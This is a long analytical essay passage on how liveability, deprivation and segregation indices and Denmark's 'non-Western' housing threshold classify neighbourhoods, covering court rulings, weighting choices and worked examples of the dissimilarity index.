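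The team also tried to keep the regression on opinions from attributing to residents problems they had not caused. Low rents attract people with little money, whatever the reason for the low rents. If the model leaves out some of the causes, it can wrongly link the area's low satisfaction to these residents and give their characteristics a negative weight. The first version estimated all weights at once, while the second added variables in steps. The team first used crime, nuisance, the physical environment and amenities to explain as much of the variation in satisfaction as possible. It then used origin and household type to explain only what was left over, after removing the part of each that was correlated with income. Housing types, tenure, and finally income and benefits followed.

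With this method, crime and nuisance counted for 3.6 times as much as when all indicators entered together. The "non-Western" share, which had been very prominent in the first version, contributed little, and the separate shares of Moroccans, Turks, Surinamese and Antilleans made no distinguishable contribution. When the team entered all indicators at once, the separate shares had large effects. The two sets of predictions still correlated at 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement. Models that give ethnic origin very different weights can therefore produce nearly the same map, which is strong evidence against reading such a weight as a fact about the group.

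The separate groups got into the index mainly through house prices, which were lower where more Moroccans, Turks, Surinamese or Central and Eastern Europeans lived. Leidelmeijer and colleagues suggest that Dutch buyers may prefer not to live near migrants, or that migrants may more often live where houses were already cheap. The effect was strongest in neighbourhoods from the 1920s and 1930s and from after 1990, which are popular with people on higher incomes. The team took this as a first sign that better-off buyers like to live among people similar to themselves. To separate the possible effects, it tested whether the presence of migrants affected prices independently of nuisance, but the results were not robust.

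If the first explanation is even partly right, the index turned some buyers' dislike of their neighbours into a lower liveability score for the street. Leidelmeijer and colleagues also saw a danger in how cities might act on the scores. A city that finds that crime caused a low score will sensibly spend more on enforcement, but one that finds that its population caused the score might decide to aim for fewer migrants. They call that conclusion contestable because part of the effect probably comes from who can afford to live where.

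### What version 3.0 removed

In *Leefbaarometer 3.0 Instrumentontwikkeling*, Mandemakers, Leidelmeijer and colleagues (2021) removed every indicator that refers to migration background, age, benefits, household composition or education, mostly for political reasons. Members of parliament had asked questions about the ethnic indicators amid wider concern about algorithms at the police and the tax authority, and the interior ministry had promised to leave indicators of migration background out of the new version.

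The team interviewed several critics, including van Schie, who wrote the dissertation on Dutch government data. Most of the experts thought the government should not use migration background or household composition, even where the statistical link with liveability was plausible. The new screening rules reflect this view. No indicator may touch on citizens' fundamental rights, risk being seen as stigmatising, or create perverse incentives. The last two rules exclude more than ethnic categories. For example, the team questions distance to a homeless shelter as an indicator, because a city could raise its score by closing the shelter.

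The current version groups its 94 indicators under the physical environment, the housing stock, amenities, social cohesion, and nuisance and insecurity. New indicators include heat stress, air quality, overcrowded homes, parking pressure, and residents' own sense of cohesion and safety. Some can still act as proxies for the deleted ones, since overcrowding, for instance, is more common among poorer households. The current version also measures how mixed an area is by stage of life, although it no longer includes age itself. Perception now counts enough that the 2024 measurement found a slight worsening under nuisance and insecurity because people felt less safe, even though police had recorded somewhat fewer offences.

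The developers defend both versions on the grounds that the index predicts and does not explain. Mandemakers and colleagues give the example of old houses. If poor maintenance makes residents of older streets less happy, and there is no data on maintenance, the age of the houses will get a negative weight. The prediction is useful even though age is not the cause of the unhappiness. They add that a weight cannot be interpreted on its own. The negative weight for living beside a railway is what remains after the index has separately counted train noise and the convenience of a nearby station, and it would change if either were left out.

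They also defend how the weights are derived. In Belgium, Germany and Denmark, policymakers choose the criteria for vulnerable neighbourhoods, and neither the criteria nor the cut-offs have to reflect how residents experience the place. The Dutch weights come from what residents report and what buyers pay. This is a good argument for the Dutch weights when the task is to find areas where people are probably unhappy with their surroundings. In the trials of version 2.0, local experts in fourteen municipalities and regions generally recognised the map, though Leidelmeijer and colleagues warn that years of using the old version may have shaped what those experts expected to see.

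Critics reply that officials use the index for more than finding places. Mandemakers and colleagues admit that policymakers sometimes pick a few indicators and try to change them, and that publishing the weights makes this misuse easier. Weights set by residents and buyers may also reflect the buyers' prejudices. The new version, which leaves out the ethnic indicators, predicts residents' opinions better than the old one did, which undermines the claim that those indicators were needed. The new version also had better data and new questions about cohesion and safety, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of removing the ethnic indicators, but it does show that the government can have a working index without them.

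### The Rotterdam Act

The Act on Extraordinary Measures for Urban Problems, in force since 2006, lets Dutch municipalities ask the government to designate areas where newcomers need a permit to rent a home. People who have lived in the region for less than six years can get one only if they have an income from work, a pension or student finance. The law, nicknamed the Rotterdam Act after the city that lobbied for it, does not mention ethnic origin.

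A single mother of two on welfare moved to Rotterdam in 2005 and was living in Tarwewijk, in the south of the city, when her landlord wanted her flat back and offered her a larger one with a garden in the same district. The government had since designated Tarwewijk, and in 2007 the city refused her a permit for the new flat because she had lived in the region for less than six years and had no income from work. She took the case, *Garib v. the Netherlands*, to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2017 its Grand Chamber ruled by twelve votes to five that the refusal had not violated her freedom to choose where to live.

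A municipality that applies for designation must show that the measure is necessary, and Mandemakers and colleagues report that municipalities have used the Leefbaarometer to do so. When senators raised the matter, the minister replied in July 2021 that the index and the measure were separate instruments, that a refusal could not be attributed one-to-one to the index, and that a municipality could also support its application with other data. The reply is correct in that clerks do not look up a liveability score before refusing a permit. But the score was part of the case for designating the streets where clerks must check people's income.

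Justus Uitermark, Cody Hochstenbach and Wouter van Gent criticised this use of numbers in *The statistical politics of exceptional territories* (2017), arguing that such statistics present marginalised groups as a threat to liveability and so make their exclusion look like a technical matter. Version 2.0 of the Leefbaarometer supports their argument, because the share of residents on welfare was one of its indicators. A law that keeps out newcomers on welfare reduces that share and raises the score, even if residents notice no difference. Researchers who want to find out whether the law works therefore need outcome measures that do not include the share of residents on welfare.

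*Exclusion as urban policy* (2018), by the same three researchers, examines the law's effects in Rotterdam. The law reduced the number of people without work who moved into the designated areas, but the researchers found no evidence that it improved safety or liveability. The people it excluded had fewer places to live and tended to end up in other poor neighbourhoods. The researchers were also critics of the law, and a different team might have been more hopeful about its long-term effects. Still, those who defend a measure that restricts where people may live should have to show that it works. Version 3.0 of the index no longer counts benefits or origin, which makes it a fairer test of such measures, since a city can't raise its score simply by changing those two shares.

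### England's Indices of Deprivation

The English government's Indices of Deprivation 2025 rank 33,755 small areas, most with 1,000 to 3,000 residents, from most to least deprived. They measure seven kinds of disadvantage, called domains, and combine them into the Index of Multiple Deprivation. They do not try to predict what residents think of their surroundings.

| Domain | Weight |
|---|---|
| Income | 22.5% |
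| Employment | 22.5% |
| Education, skills and training | 13.5% |
| Health and disability | 13.5% |
| Crime | 9.3% |
| Barriers to housing and services | 9.3% |
| Living environment | 9.3% |

Experts and officials chose these weights, rather than estimating them by regression, and gave the largest to income and employment. Anyone who disagrees with the weights can at least see what they are. None of the domains includes an ethnic indicator.

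The statisticians do not average the raw figures. They rank all areas within each domain and convert the ranks with a formula that stretches out the deprived end. If R is an area's position, from 0 for the least deprived to 1 for the most deprived, its score for the domain is

−23 × ln(1 − R × (1 − e^(−100/23)))

On a scale from 0 for the least deprived area to 1 for the most deprived, the formula gives about 16 points to an area exactly in the middle, about 50 to one at 0.9, and 100 to the most deprived. It is meant to prevent a strength in one domain from cancelling out a serious problem in another. For example, if health and crime have equal weights, an area that is the worst in the country for health and the best for crime has the same average position as an area in the middle for both. The formula gives the first area 50 points and the second about 16.

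From April 2026, the 2025 edition of the index feeds into the formula that divides central funding among English councils. A separate programme, Pride in Place, gives selected neighbourhoods up to £20 million each over ten years and used the previous edition as one of its criteria. Both this index and Rotterdam's counted people on low incomes. In England, a high share of them is an argument for sending money to an area, whereas in Rotterdam it helped to justify keeping more of them out.

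The English approach has its own awkward incentive, because a council may lose funding in the next edition of the index if its poorest tenants leave. It also misses the many poor households in areas that are not deprived overall, since a grant to the most deprived tenth of areas does not reach them. The government's guidance warns against treating an area's rank as a description of the people in it.

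Even without ethnic categories, definitions make a large difference to the ranking. The 2025 edition counts people as poor based on their income after housing costs, which the previous edition ignored. A family with an average wage and a very high rent can now count as deprived. This moved parts of London up the ranking, although nothing had happened there between editions that would explain such a jump. The new definition is arguably better, since money spent on rent is not available for food. But the statisticians could reasonably have chosen a different one, and their choice can affect how much funding a council receives.

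### How much a ranking depends on its recipe

The choice of weights in a deprivation index matters most near a cut-off. For example, in a hypothetical area A, 15 percent of adults are unemployed and 30 percent have no diploma, while in area B both figures are 20 percent. With equal weights, A scores 22.5 and B scores 20. If unemployment is weighted at 0.75 and lack of a diploma at 0.25, A scores 18.75 and B still scores 20. If there are funds for only one area, A gets them under the first weighting and B under the second.

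CalEnviroScreen, a tool of California's environmental protection agency, scores the state's roughly 8,000 census tracts on pollution and on how vulnerable their residents are, using indicators such as air quality, asthma, poverty and unemployment. It multiplies the two scores, and tracts in the top quarter count as disadvantaged. State law reserves part of the income from California's carbon market for these tracts.

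Benjamin Huynh, Elizabeth Chin and colleagues rebuilt the tool from public data in *Mitigating allocative tradeoffs and harms in an environmental justice data tool* (2024). They then varied design choices that had no single right answer, such as which health problems to include, how to put different indicators on a common scale, and whether to multiply or average the parts. About 16 percent of all tracts could gain or lose disadvantaged status through such changes. The researchers estimate that the status roughly doubles the funding a tract receives, which adds up to about $2 billion over four years (plausible range $1.6 to $2.4 billion).

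Some of these choices also favour one group over another without referring to ethnic origin. The tool measures asthma by emergency department visits. Immigrants without insurance may avoid hospitals, so a neighbourhood where many of them live can look healthier than it is. Huynh and colleagues also point out that someone with a political interest in the result could pick the version that favours their own voters and defend every step as reasonable.

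The 16 percent figure includes every tract whose status changes under at least one of the alternatives, so it is not an error rate. Most tracts keep their status under all of them, and an index is a sound basis for decisions about those tracts. The problems are concentrated near the cut-off, where a government that draws a hard line treats nearly identical places very differently. It could publish how many reasonable versions of the index put each area above the line, and look more closely at areas that qualify under only some. For the Leefbaarometer, a correlation of 0.96 between two methods is reassuring for a national map, but a street close to the cut-off could still fall on different sides of it depending on the method.

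## Denmark's housing law and the "non-Western" threshold

In Denmark, the "non-Western" category can affect whether people keep their homes. Since 2018, officials have classified public housing estates by their residents' work, income, schooling, convictions and origin. The non-profit housing associations that own the estates must give up most of the ordinary family flats on some of them. Unlike the Rotterdam Act, which screens newcomers, the Danish law can also remove tenants who have lived on an estate for decades.

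### Thresholds and indices

A threshold rule triggers a measure once a number passes a set value. When Danish officials draw up their list of problem estates, they compare each figure with its own cut-off and count how many cut-offs the estate has passed. They do not combine the figures into an index, in which a good result on one indicator can make up for a bad result on another.

Only public housing areas with at least 1,000 residents can go on the list. An area of that size counts as "disadvantaged" if it meets at least two of the four social criteria in the Public Housing Act. The table applies these criteria to two invented estates.

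| Criterion | Cut-off | Estate A | Estate B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents aged 18 to 64 outside work and education | More than 40% | 39% | 41% |
| Residents with a criminal conviction | At least 3 times the national rate | 2.9 times | 3.1 times |
| Residents aged 30 to 59 with only basic schooling | More than 60% | 59% | 25% |
| Average gross income | Below 55% of the region's average | 56% | 85% |

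The law classifies estate B as disadvantaged but not estate A. A narrowly misses all four cut-offs, while B only just meets two and has far better schooling and incomes. Most indices would rank A as worse off.

Anyone with the figures can check the result of such a rule, there are no weights to dispute, and a minister can't quietly spare a friendly municipality. But two of the criteria depend on what happens elsewhere. If the national conviction rate is 0.7 percent, the cut-off is 2.1 percent, and an estate at 2.2 percent meets the criterion. If the national rate rises to 0.8 percent, the cut-off becomes 2.4 percent, and the estate no longer meets the criterion, even with the same number of convicted residents.

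### From the list to redevelopment

Origin comes in at the next step, where a disadvantaged area becomes a "parallel society" if more than 50 percent of its residents are immigrants or descendants from "non-Western" countries. After five consecutive years as a parallel society, it becomes a "transformation area". The two categories were called "ghettos" and "hard ghettos" until 2021, when the government dropped the word but kept the criterion, as MiGAZIN's *Dänemarks „Ghetto-Gesetz“* (2026) points out.

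In a transformation area, the landlord and the municipality must draw up a plan to reduce public family housing to at most 40 percent of all homes by 1 January 2030. Family housing here means ordinary rented flats, not homes reserved for students or the elderly. According to the Eastern High Court (2023), one of Denmark's two regional courts of appeal, the landlord and the municipality choose the method. They can, for example, turn family flats into homes for young or elderly people, build private housing, or sell or demolish flats.

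The number of tenants displaced depends on how a landlord reduces public family housing to 40 percent of an estate. Suppose an estate has 1,000 homes, all public family flats. The landlord could reach 40 percent by selling or converting 600 of them, which would displace up to 600 households. If it only added private homes, it would need to build 1,500, bringing the total to 2,500. Few estates have that much space, so in practice many plans involve ending leases. Atalay explains that before a landlord can sell flats to a private developer, it has to terminate the leases of tenants who fail to meet criteria set by the municipal council.

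The rule is based on the origins of residents across the whole estate, but the plan affects individual homes. Tenants in a block that the landlord sells must move even if they are of Danish origin, while "non-Western" tenants can stay in a block that the landlord keeps.

### The list of December 2026

The housing ministry's latest lists, published on 1 December 2026, include six disadvantaged areas, four of which are parallel societies, according to The Copenhagen Star's *Number of parallel societies in Denmark continues to decline* (2026). In 2018 there were 43 disadvantaged areas and 29 parallel societies. The four remaining parallel societies are Tåstrupgård in Høje-Taastrup, Bispehaven and Gellerupparken/Toveshøj in Aarhus, and Vollsmose in Odense. A milder category, for areas where the state requires preventive measures, shrank from 61 areas to 58 over the past year.

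The other two disadvantaged areas, Byparken/Skovparken in Svendborg and Gammel Jennumparken in Randers, have at least 1,000 residents and meet two or more of the same social criteria, but no more than half of their residents are "non-Western". While that remains true, they cannot become transformation areas, however long they stay on the list. The question of whether the law discriminates is largely about the difference in treatment between estates like these two and the other four.

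### How Nøjsomhed left the list

Nøjsomhed, an estate in Helsingør, north of Copenhagen, went on the list in 2018. In 2019 its landlord, the housing association Boliggården, adopted a plan to get the estate off the list. In January 2020 Boliggården told tenants in seven stairwells that they would have to move so it could rebuild that part of the estate. The government removed Nøjsomhed from the list in December 2021 because it no longer had more than 1,000 residents, according to Jyllands-Posten's *Højesteret* (2026).

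Boliggården ended leases in Nøjsomhed to keep it from being classified as a hard ghetto, at a time when the law did not yet oblige it to cut family housing there. MiGAZIN reports 96 terminated leases, while The Jerusalem Post's *Danish court backs 'ghetto law' evictions, hard line stance on immigration* reports 91. Boliggården planned to redesign the flats mainly for working people aged 50 and over. Larsen (2026), in *Principiel sag kan hive tæppet væk under ghettoloven*, reports that one family had to leave in 2022 after living there for 25 years.

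Landlords have this incentive because the consequences of passing a threshold are so large compared with the change needed to avoid it. Take an invented estate with 1,040 residents, 530 of whom (51 percent) are "non-Western". Its landlord could get it off the list of parallel societies in any of these ways:

- Twenty "non-Western" residents leave and nobody replaces them. The share is then 510 out of 1,020, which is exactly 50 percent and no longer "more than" 50.
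- Ten "non-Western" residents leave and ten people of Danish or Western origin take their places, which gives 520 out of 1,040.
- Forty-one residents of any origin leave, and the estate has 999 people.

If an estate has N residents and a "non-Western" share of s, at least N × (2s − 1) "non-Western" residents have to leave to bring the share down to 50 percent, or half as many if people not classed as "non-Western" replace them. An estate of 1,040 people with a share of 75 percent would need 520 to leave without being replaced. For such an estate, getting below 1,000 residents is much easier than lowering the share to 50 percent.

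Nøjsomhed came off the list because of its population size, which doesn't measure poverty, crime or schooling. The residents' circumstances may also have improved, but the rule did not require it. A change of residents could also raise an area's score in the older Leefbaarometer, but only slightly for each household. Under a threshold rule, almost all of the reward comes from the last few households needed to bring an area below the line. A landlord whose area is just above the line therefore has a strong reason to move people out, while one whose area is far above it may gain nothing from a modest improvement.

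### What a shorter list shows

The government argues that the law works. In B.T.'s *Endnu et boligområde bliver fjernet fra listen over parallelsamfund* (2026), housing minister Jacob Mark calls the decline in parallel societies a tremendous success because more children now grow up among parents with jobs and an education, and fewer among criminal neighbours. He also says that people of all backgrounds should want to live on these estates and feel safe there. He considers the government's goal of having no parallel societies left by 2030 fairly realistic.

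Part of the case for the law is strong. The law aims to change who lives on particular estates, and the number of estates above the thresholds has fallen by more than four-fifths. A mixed population may also be good in itself, for example because children of different backgrounds then share a school. The social criteria describe real hardship, and leaving an estate alone when two in five adults are neither working nor studying is also a political choice that affects its residents.

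An estate's removal from the list is not enough evidence that its residents are better off. The only estate to leave the list in 2026 was Sundparken in Horsens. B.T. explains that more of its residents had found work, while The Copenhagen Star attributes the change to a fall in the share of residents outside the labour market. That share can fall without any resident finding a job. In a hypothetical estate with 600 working-age adults, 250 (42 percent) are outside work and education. If 20 of them move away and 20 people with jobs take over their flats, the share falls to 230 out of 600 (38 percent), and the estate no longer meets the labour-market criterion.

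Parliament has made "flexible letting" compulsory in disadvantaged areas of Denmark, so landlords there must give applicants with jobs priority for vacant flats. Observers cited by B.T. say it is logical that fewer estates are on the list, since parliament has made it easier to get off. The minister takes the shorter list as proof that an active housing policy works. Both can be right, because the policy directly changes the mix of residents. To learn whether it also helps people, researchers would need more than the yearly count of estates. They would have to follow individuals, including those who moved out or never got a flat, and compare them with similar people elsewhere, which Denmark's population registers make possible.

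The list also does not show whether the country as a whole is less segregated. Jäger (2026), in *Nyt danmarkskort*, reports Statistics Denmark figures showing that the number of areas where ethnic Danes are a minority has risen. The official list covers only large public estates that also meet the social criteria, so these figures do not contradict it. An estate can leave the list while ethnic Danes become a smaller share of the population in the surrounding district.

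The harm is easier to see. More than 1,000 residents of Mjølnerparken, an estate in Copenhagen, have had to move, according to Gammelgaard (2026), in *Ekspert advarer mod dansk parallelsamfundslov*. Residents of Sundparken still have to move even though the estate is no longer on the list, as Politiken's *Boligområdet blev pillet af 'ghettolisten'* (2026) reported the day after its removal. A family that likes its new flat may have lost little, but one that had lived among relatives and friends for 25 years may have lost a great deal, and the official criteria measure neither outcome.

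### Direct and indirect discrimination

A 2000 EU directive prohibits discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin in access to goods and services, including housing. Every member state has to put the directive into its national law.

Direct discrimination means treating a person worse than another because of race or ethnic origin, as when a landlord refuses to let to Kurds. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule puts people of a certain origin at a particular disadvantage. If a landlord lets only to people whose grandparents lived in the town, the rule does not mention origin, but hardly any immigrant family can meet it.

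Whether discrimination is direct or indirect determines which defences are available. An indirectly discriminatory rule is lawful if it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. A landlord who requires proof of income, for example, may exclude more people from one group than from another and still be justified. There is no such general defence for direct discrimination in housing. If the "non-Western" criterion amounts to a criterion of ethnic origin and leads to worse treatment, the Danish government cannot justify it by showing that it helps integration.

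Two earlier judgments of the EU's Court of Justice support opposite sides of the dispute. In 2015 the Court considered a Bulgarian electricity company that had placed its meters some six metres up in a mainly Roma district, although it put them at normal height elsewhere. The Court held that a shopkeeper there who was not Roma could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination, because she suffered the same treatment as her neighbours. This helps the Danish tenants, since the housing law also treats everyone in an area alike because of who the majority are. In 2017 the Court considered a Danish finance company that had asked a borrower for extra proof of identity because he was born in Bosnia. The Court held that a country of birth was not enough to establish ethnic origin, which helps the Danish government.

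### The EU Court's judgment of December 2025

Case C-417/23 reached the EU Court from disputes on two estates, Ringparken in Slagelse and Mjølnerparken in Copenhagen. Both were transformation areas, so the law required their landlords to cut family housing. In Slagelse, the housing association sued tenants who disputed their notices, seeking a declaration that the terminations were lawful. In Copenhagen, eleven tenants challenged the ministry's approval of the redevelopment plan, according to the EU Court's *CJEU summary of request for preliminary ruling*. The Eastern High Court asked the EU Court how to interpret the directive. The EU Court explains EU law in this procedure, and the national court then decides the dispute.

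The Court of Justice of the European Union gave its answer on 18 December 2025 and summarised it in *Forbud mod forskelsbehandling* (2025). It described ethnic origin as a combination of elements, including nationality, religion, language, cultural background, traditions and place of residence. Neither nationality nor a person's or their parents' country of birth is enough alone to establish ethnic origin. But a general criterion that covers many ethnic origins can still be directly or inseparably linked to ethnic origin. This removed one of the simplest defences of the law, that "non-Western" people come from too many different groups to form an ethnic category.

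The Court also compared residents of a transformation area with residents of areas that have similar social problems but do not exceed the 50 percent line, such as the Svendborg and Randers estates on the current list. Residents of a transformation area seem to run a greater risk of losing their leases early, which might amount to worse treatment. Offensive or stigmatising language in the law or its preparatory documents may also be relevant, as may the documents' account of why politicians chose the criterion.

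The Court left the conclusions to the Danish courts. They first had to decide whether the criterion is based on the ethnic origin of most residents and leads to worse treatment. If not, they had to examine whether the law nevertheless puts people from one or more ethnic groups at a particular disadvantage. If it does, they had to weigh its purpose of social cohesion and integration against the harm, including to the right to respect for the home.

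The Court also asked why, if redevelopment promotes cohesion, the duty does not apply to equally troubled estates with fewer "non-Western" residents. This question is central to the government's defence. One answer is that the government wants to tackle cultural separation as well as poverty. Morten Bødskov, the immigration minister, talks of "mental parallel societies" where Danish values, norms and rules do not apply. A high concentration of recent migrants may slow language learning, which gives the state a reason to treat such estates differently.

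But this answer makes the other part of the defence harder. If "non-Western" is only a statistical grouping of countries, as Statistics Denmark maintains, it is a poor guide to values or language. It includes the Aarhus-born lawyer but not a Romanian who arrived last month and speaks no Danish. If the category stands for a cultural divide, it fits the aim better, but the Court defines ethnic origin by language, traditions and cultural background. To avoid this problem, a government could measure residents' Danish skills or length of stay directly.

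Legal scholars stress different parts of the judgment. Sarah Ganty thinks the Court demanded too much before it would infer ethnic origin. The title of Atalay's commentary, *When Context Disappears*, points to the setting in which politicians passed the law. *Race Discrimination and Access to Public Housing* also places the law within a strict migration policy, including limits on family reunification that affect Danish citizens too, particularly those born abroad. Frederik Waage, a law professor at the University of Southern Denmark, notes that the ruling gave Danish courts some leeway.

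### The Danish Supreme Court's judgment of November 2026

According to the Eastern High Court, the Danish Supreme Court (Højesteret) paused seven cases from Nøjsomhed in December 2022. The Supreme Court heard them on 6 and 9 November 2026 and gave judgment on 23 November. It upheld a lower court's ruling and found neither direct nor indirect discrimination (Højesteret, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet*, 2026).

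The Supreme Court reasoned that the criterion of "immigrants and descendants from non-Western countries" is neutral and does not measure ethnic origin. According to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the court therefore found that even if Boliggården had wanted to bring the "non-Western" share down to 50 percent or less, this would not have been direct discrimination, because the criterion itself is lawful.

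Supporters of that finding can point out that the category includes Ukrainians, Japanese and Nigerians, who share neither a language nor a religion, and that the agency drew its line largely by residence rights. But the EU Court had already said that a category's breadth does not rule out a link with ethnic origin. Residence rights also cannot explain the whole category, because a descendant who is a Danish citizen has the same right to live in Denmark as other citizens and is "non-Western" only because of her parents. According to the EU Court's press release, a child of two Danish-born Danish citizens can count as a descendant if both parents have kept a foreign citizenship. A rule that classifies people by their parents rather than by their own birthplace and citizenship is based on ancestry, which is much closer to ethnic origin than the word "neutral" suggests. The UN Special Rapporteurs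 (2022), independent experts who intervened in the Mjølnerparken case, argued that "non-Western" is a racial category based on descent and national or ethnic origin.

On indirect discrimination, the Supreme Court found no evidence that Boliggården's terminations had put particular ethnic groups at a disadvantage. The tenants had accused the association of choosing flats where especially many "non-Western" people lived, which it denied. Larsen (2026) reports in *Almen Modstand* that the Court also noted that Boliggården neither had nor has information on nationality or ethnicity. That weakens the charge of deliberate selection but matters less for indirect discrimination, since a neutral-looking choice can burden one group more even if the landlord doesn't know who belongs to it.

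Comparing the "non-Western" share of residents in the seven stairwells with the share across the estate could settle the factual dispute. If the share were 53 percent in the stairwells and 52 percent across the estate, the choice of stairwells would look harmless, but if it were 80 percent in the stairwells, the landlord would need to explain the choice. The population register holds the data for this comparison, but the comparison would show only the "non-Western" share. Denmark does not register ethnic groups, so tenants who need to prove a disadvantage for Kurds or Somalis have little evidence beyond countries of birth.

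Eddie Khawaja, the tenants' lawyer, objects that the judges examined the wording of the law more closely than its use in practice. Almen Modstand, a tenants' movement against the law, accuses the Court of failing as the highest guarantor of legal rights. Waage is more measured, but he too thinks the Danish courts are taking full advantage of their leeway. The minister welcomed the judgment and said the law strengthens security, cohesion and integration. Boliggården acknowledged that its decision had affected people and their homes, and said rehousing them had been important to it.

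### The Slagelse and Mjølnerparken cases

The Nøjsomhed judgment does not formally settle the two cases that were referred to the EU Court. Those cases returned to the Eastern High Court, which has to apply the EU judgment to their facts. Boliggården redeveloped to stay out of the strictest class, whereas the landlords in Slagelse and Copenhagen acted under the legal duty that comes with it. The EU Court's comparison with similar estates below the 50 percent line fits the Slagelse and Copenhagen cases better. But all three cases concern the same wording in the same Act, so the tenants' lawyers now have to persuade a lower court that a criterion the Supreme Court called neutral is related to ethnic origin.

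Redevelopment has moved faster than the courts. The ministry approved the Mjølnerparken plan in September 2019. In December 2021 the housing association Bo-Vita announced the sale of two of the estate's blocks to NREP, a property investor, and Copenhagen's city council approved the sale in June 2022, according to *Tenants v Danish Housing and Planning Agency* (2023), a court filing in the tenants' case. The council's approval came five months before the Eastern High Court decided to refer the dispute and three and a half years before the EU Court answered. A ruling for the tenants could still bring compensation or change the rules for other estates, but returning flats that an investor now owns would be hard. The minister believes some municipalities and landlords elsewhere had been waiting for the Supreme Court, and he expects all of them to speed up.

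## Measuring and simulating segregation

Denmark's list covers only large public estates, so it cannot show whether a whole city is becoming more or less segregated. To measure that, researchers need a single figure that covers every area. Some also simulate a city's residents to find out how the pattern could have come about. Both methods require them to sort residents into groups first.

### The dissimilarity index

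The dissimilarity index, a standard measure of segregation, compares how two groups are distributed over the areas of a city:

D = ½ × sum over all areas of |aᵢ/A − bᵢ/B|

Here aᵢ is the number of members of one group who live in area i, A is the size of that group in the whole city, and bᵢ and B are the same figures for the other group. The vertical bars mean that the sign of the difference is ignored. D is 0 if the two groups have the same distribution and 1 if they have no area in common. It is also the share of one group that would have to move to match the distribution of the other.

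An invented city has three areas and 1,400 residents.

| Area | No foreign origin | Moroccan origin | Ukrainian origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 600 | 20 | 120 |
| Centre | 300 | 40 | 60 |
| South | 100 | 140 | 20 |

Under the Danish rule, both minorities are "non-Western". The group has 400 members, of whom 35 percent live in the North, 25 percent in the Centre and 40 percent in the South. The other residents are split 60, 30 and 10 percent, so

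D = ½ × (|0.35 − 0.60| + |0.25 − 0.30| + |0.40 − 0.10|) = 0.30

Under the Dutch rule that applied until 2022, Ukraine was Western. The "non-Western" group shrinks to the 200 residents of Moroccan origin, and the Ukrainians join everybody else, whose distribution stays at 60, 30 and 10 percent. Now

D = ½ × (|0.10 − 0.60| + |0.20 − 0.30| + |0.70 − 0.10|) = 0.60

The index doubles when Ukrainians are no longer counted as "non-Western", although nobody has moved. In both cases 120 "non-Western" people would have to leave the South to even out the distribution, but they make up 30 percent of the group with the Ukrainians included and 60 percent without them. Including the Ukrainians lowers the index because they live in the same areas as the majority.

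Both results are correct, but they measure different things. Someone who compared a Danish city's 0.30 with a Dutch city's 0.60 might therefore credit Danish housing policy with a difference that comes entirely from the classification.

The index also depends on where area boundaries are drawn. Merging the Centre with the South would lower the second figure from 0.60 to 0.50. It ignores where the areas lie, so two districts contribute the same amount whether they are neighbours or at opposite ends of the city. Researchers therefore often use several measures together. *Exploring the dynamics of neighbourhood ethnic segregation with agent-based modelling* (Zuccotti, Lorenz and colleagues, 2022) used the 2011 census to calculate a dissimilarity index of 0.66 for Asian residents of Bradford, a city in the north of England. About two thirds of them would have had to move to spread out like the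 rest of the population. A second measure, the chance that two randomly chosen residents belong to the same ethnic group, was 60 percent for the city as a whole and almost 73 percent for people from the same small area. A third showed that areas dominated by one group tended to lie next to each other.

### A Swedish index with three groups

With three groups, the treatment of the one in the middle can change the result. Liao, Yeh and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Mobility on the Segregation of Native and Foreign-born*, sorted the population of Sweden by birthplace into people born in Sweden (N), outside Europe (F) and elsewhere in Europe (O). These groups made up 80.4, 11.1 and 8.5 percent of the population in 2019. An area's score is

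(N/0.804 − F/0.111) ÷ (N/0.804 + F/0.111 + O/0.085)

The score is 0 if the area mirrors the country, 1 if everyone was born in Sweden and −1 if everyone was born outside Europe. (One passage in the paper gives the signs the other way round, but this is how the formula works.)

In 2025, the computational scientists who coined "data-driven new essentialism" objected that, under this index, an area counts as more segregated when more "non-Western" people live there and less segregated when more "Western" people do. One can check this by applying the formula to two invented areas and taking the distance from 0 as the degree of segregation.

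| Born in Sweden | Born outside Europe | Born elsewhere in Europe | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 300 | 100 | −0.42 |
| 600 | 300 | 200 | −0.34 |
| 600 | 400 | 100 | −0.52 |
| 950 | 20 | 30 | 0.58 |
| 950 | 120 | 30 | 0.04 |

The critics are right that the score's treatment of other Europeans is a flaw. Adding them to an area always moves its score towards 0, because they are counted only in the denominator. An area where every resident was born in Poland would score exactly 0, the same as an area whose population mirrors the country's.

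The critics are only partly right about people born outside Europe. Adding 100 of them increases the segregation score in the first area, where they are already over-represented, but reduces it nearly to 0 in the second, where almost everyone is Swedish-born. The index also counts a high concentration of Swedish-born people as segregation. About 41 percent of the people in the study lived in areas classed as segregated for this reason, against 18 percent in areas with a high concentration of people born outside Europe. The critics' labels do not fit the groups either, because an American migrant counts as born outside Europe and the Swedish-born child of Somali parents counts as native.

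Liao and colleagues studied whether people mix more during the day than at home. They used the phone locations of about 323,000 devices over seven months in 2019 to record who was in the same small area in the same half-hour. They scored segregation on a scale where values nearer 0 mean more mixing. At home, residents of segregated areas were about 0.38 from 0, whether their area was mainly Swedish-born or had many residents born outside Europe. On weekdays away from home, people from the mainly Swedish-born areas came close to 0, but people from the other areas only fell to about 0.30.

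To find out why, Liao and colleagues changed people's journeys in a simulation. They first replaced each destination, such as a café, with a random place of the same type within a kilometre, to remove any preference for places popular with one's own group. The score of people from the second kind of area fell only to 0.23. When they also gave everyone the same distribution of travel distances, the score fell to 0.07. They conclude that limited travel matters much more than a preference for similar people, and suggest improving public transport.

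The result is suggestive, but the phone data do not include birthplaces. The researchers assigned each phone the make-up of the area where it spent its nights, so the "foreign-born" group consists of people who live near many foreign-born residents. Distance may also partly reflect preference, since someone who likes the local shops has less reason to travel. The link between access to jobs by public transport and mixing was weak, with a correlation of −0.16, and the study did not test the effect of improving bus service.

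### Schelling's chessboard

The best-known simulation of segregation uses no data. In 1969 and 1971 the American economist Thomas Schelling published models in which two groups separate through the moves of individuals. In one version people stand in a line, in another they live on a grid, and in a third they enter or leave a neighbourhood with fixed borders. According to *Fifty years after the Schelling's Models of Segregation* (Ubarevičienė, van Ham and Tammaru, 2024), he started with pencil and paper on a flight and continued at home as a game with his twelve-year-old son, using the boy's coin collection.

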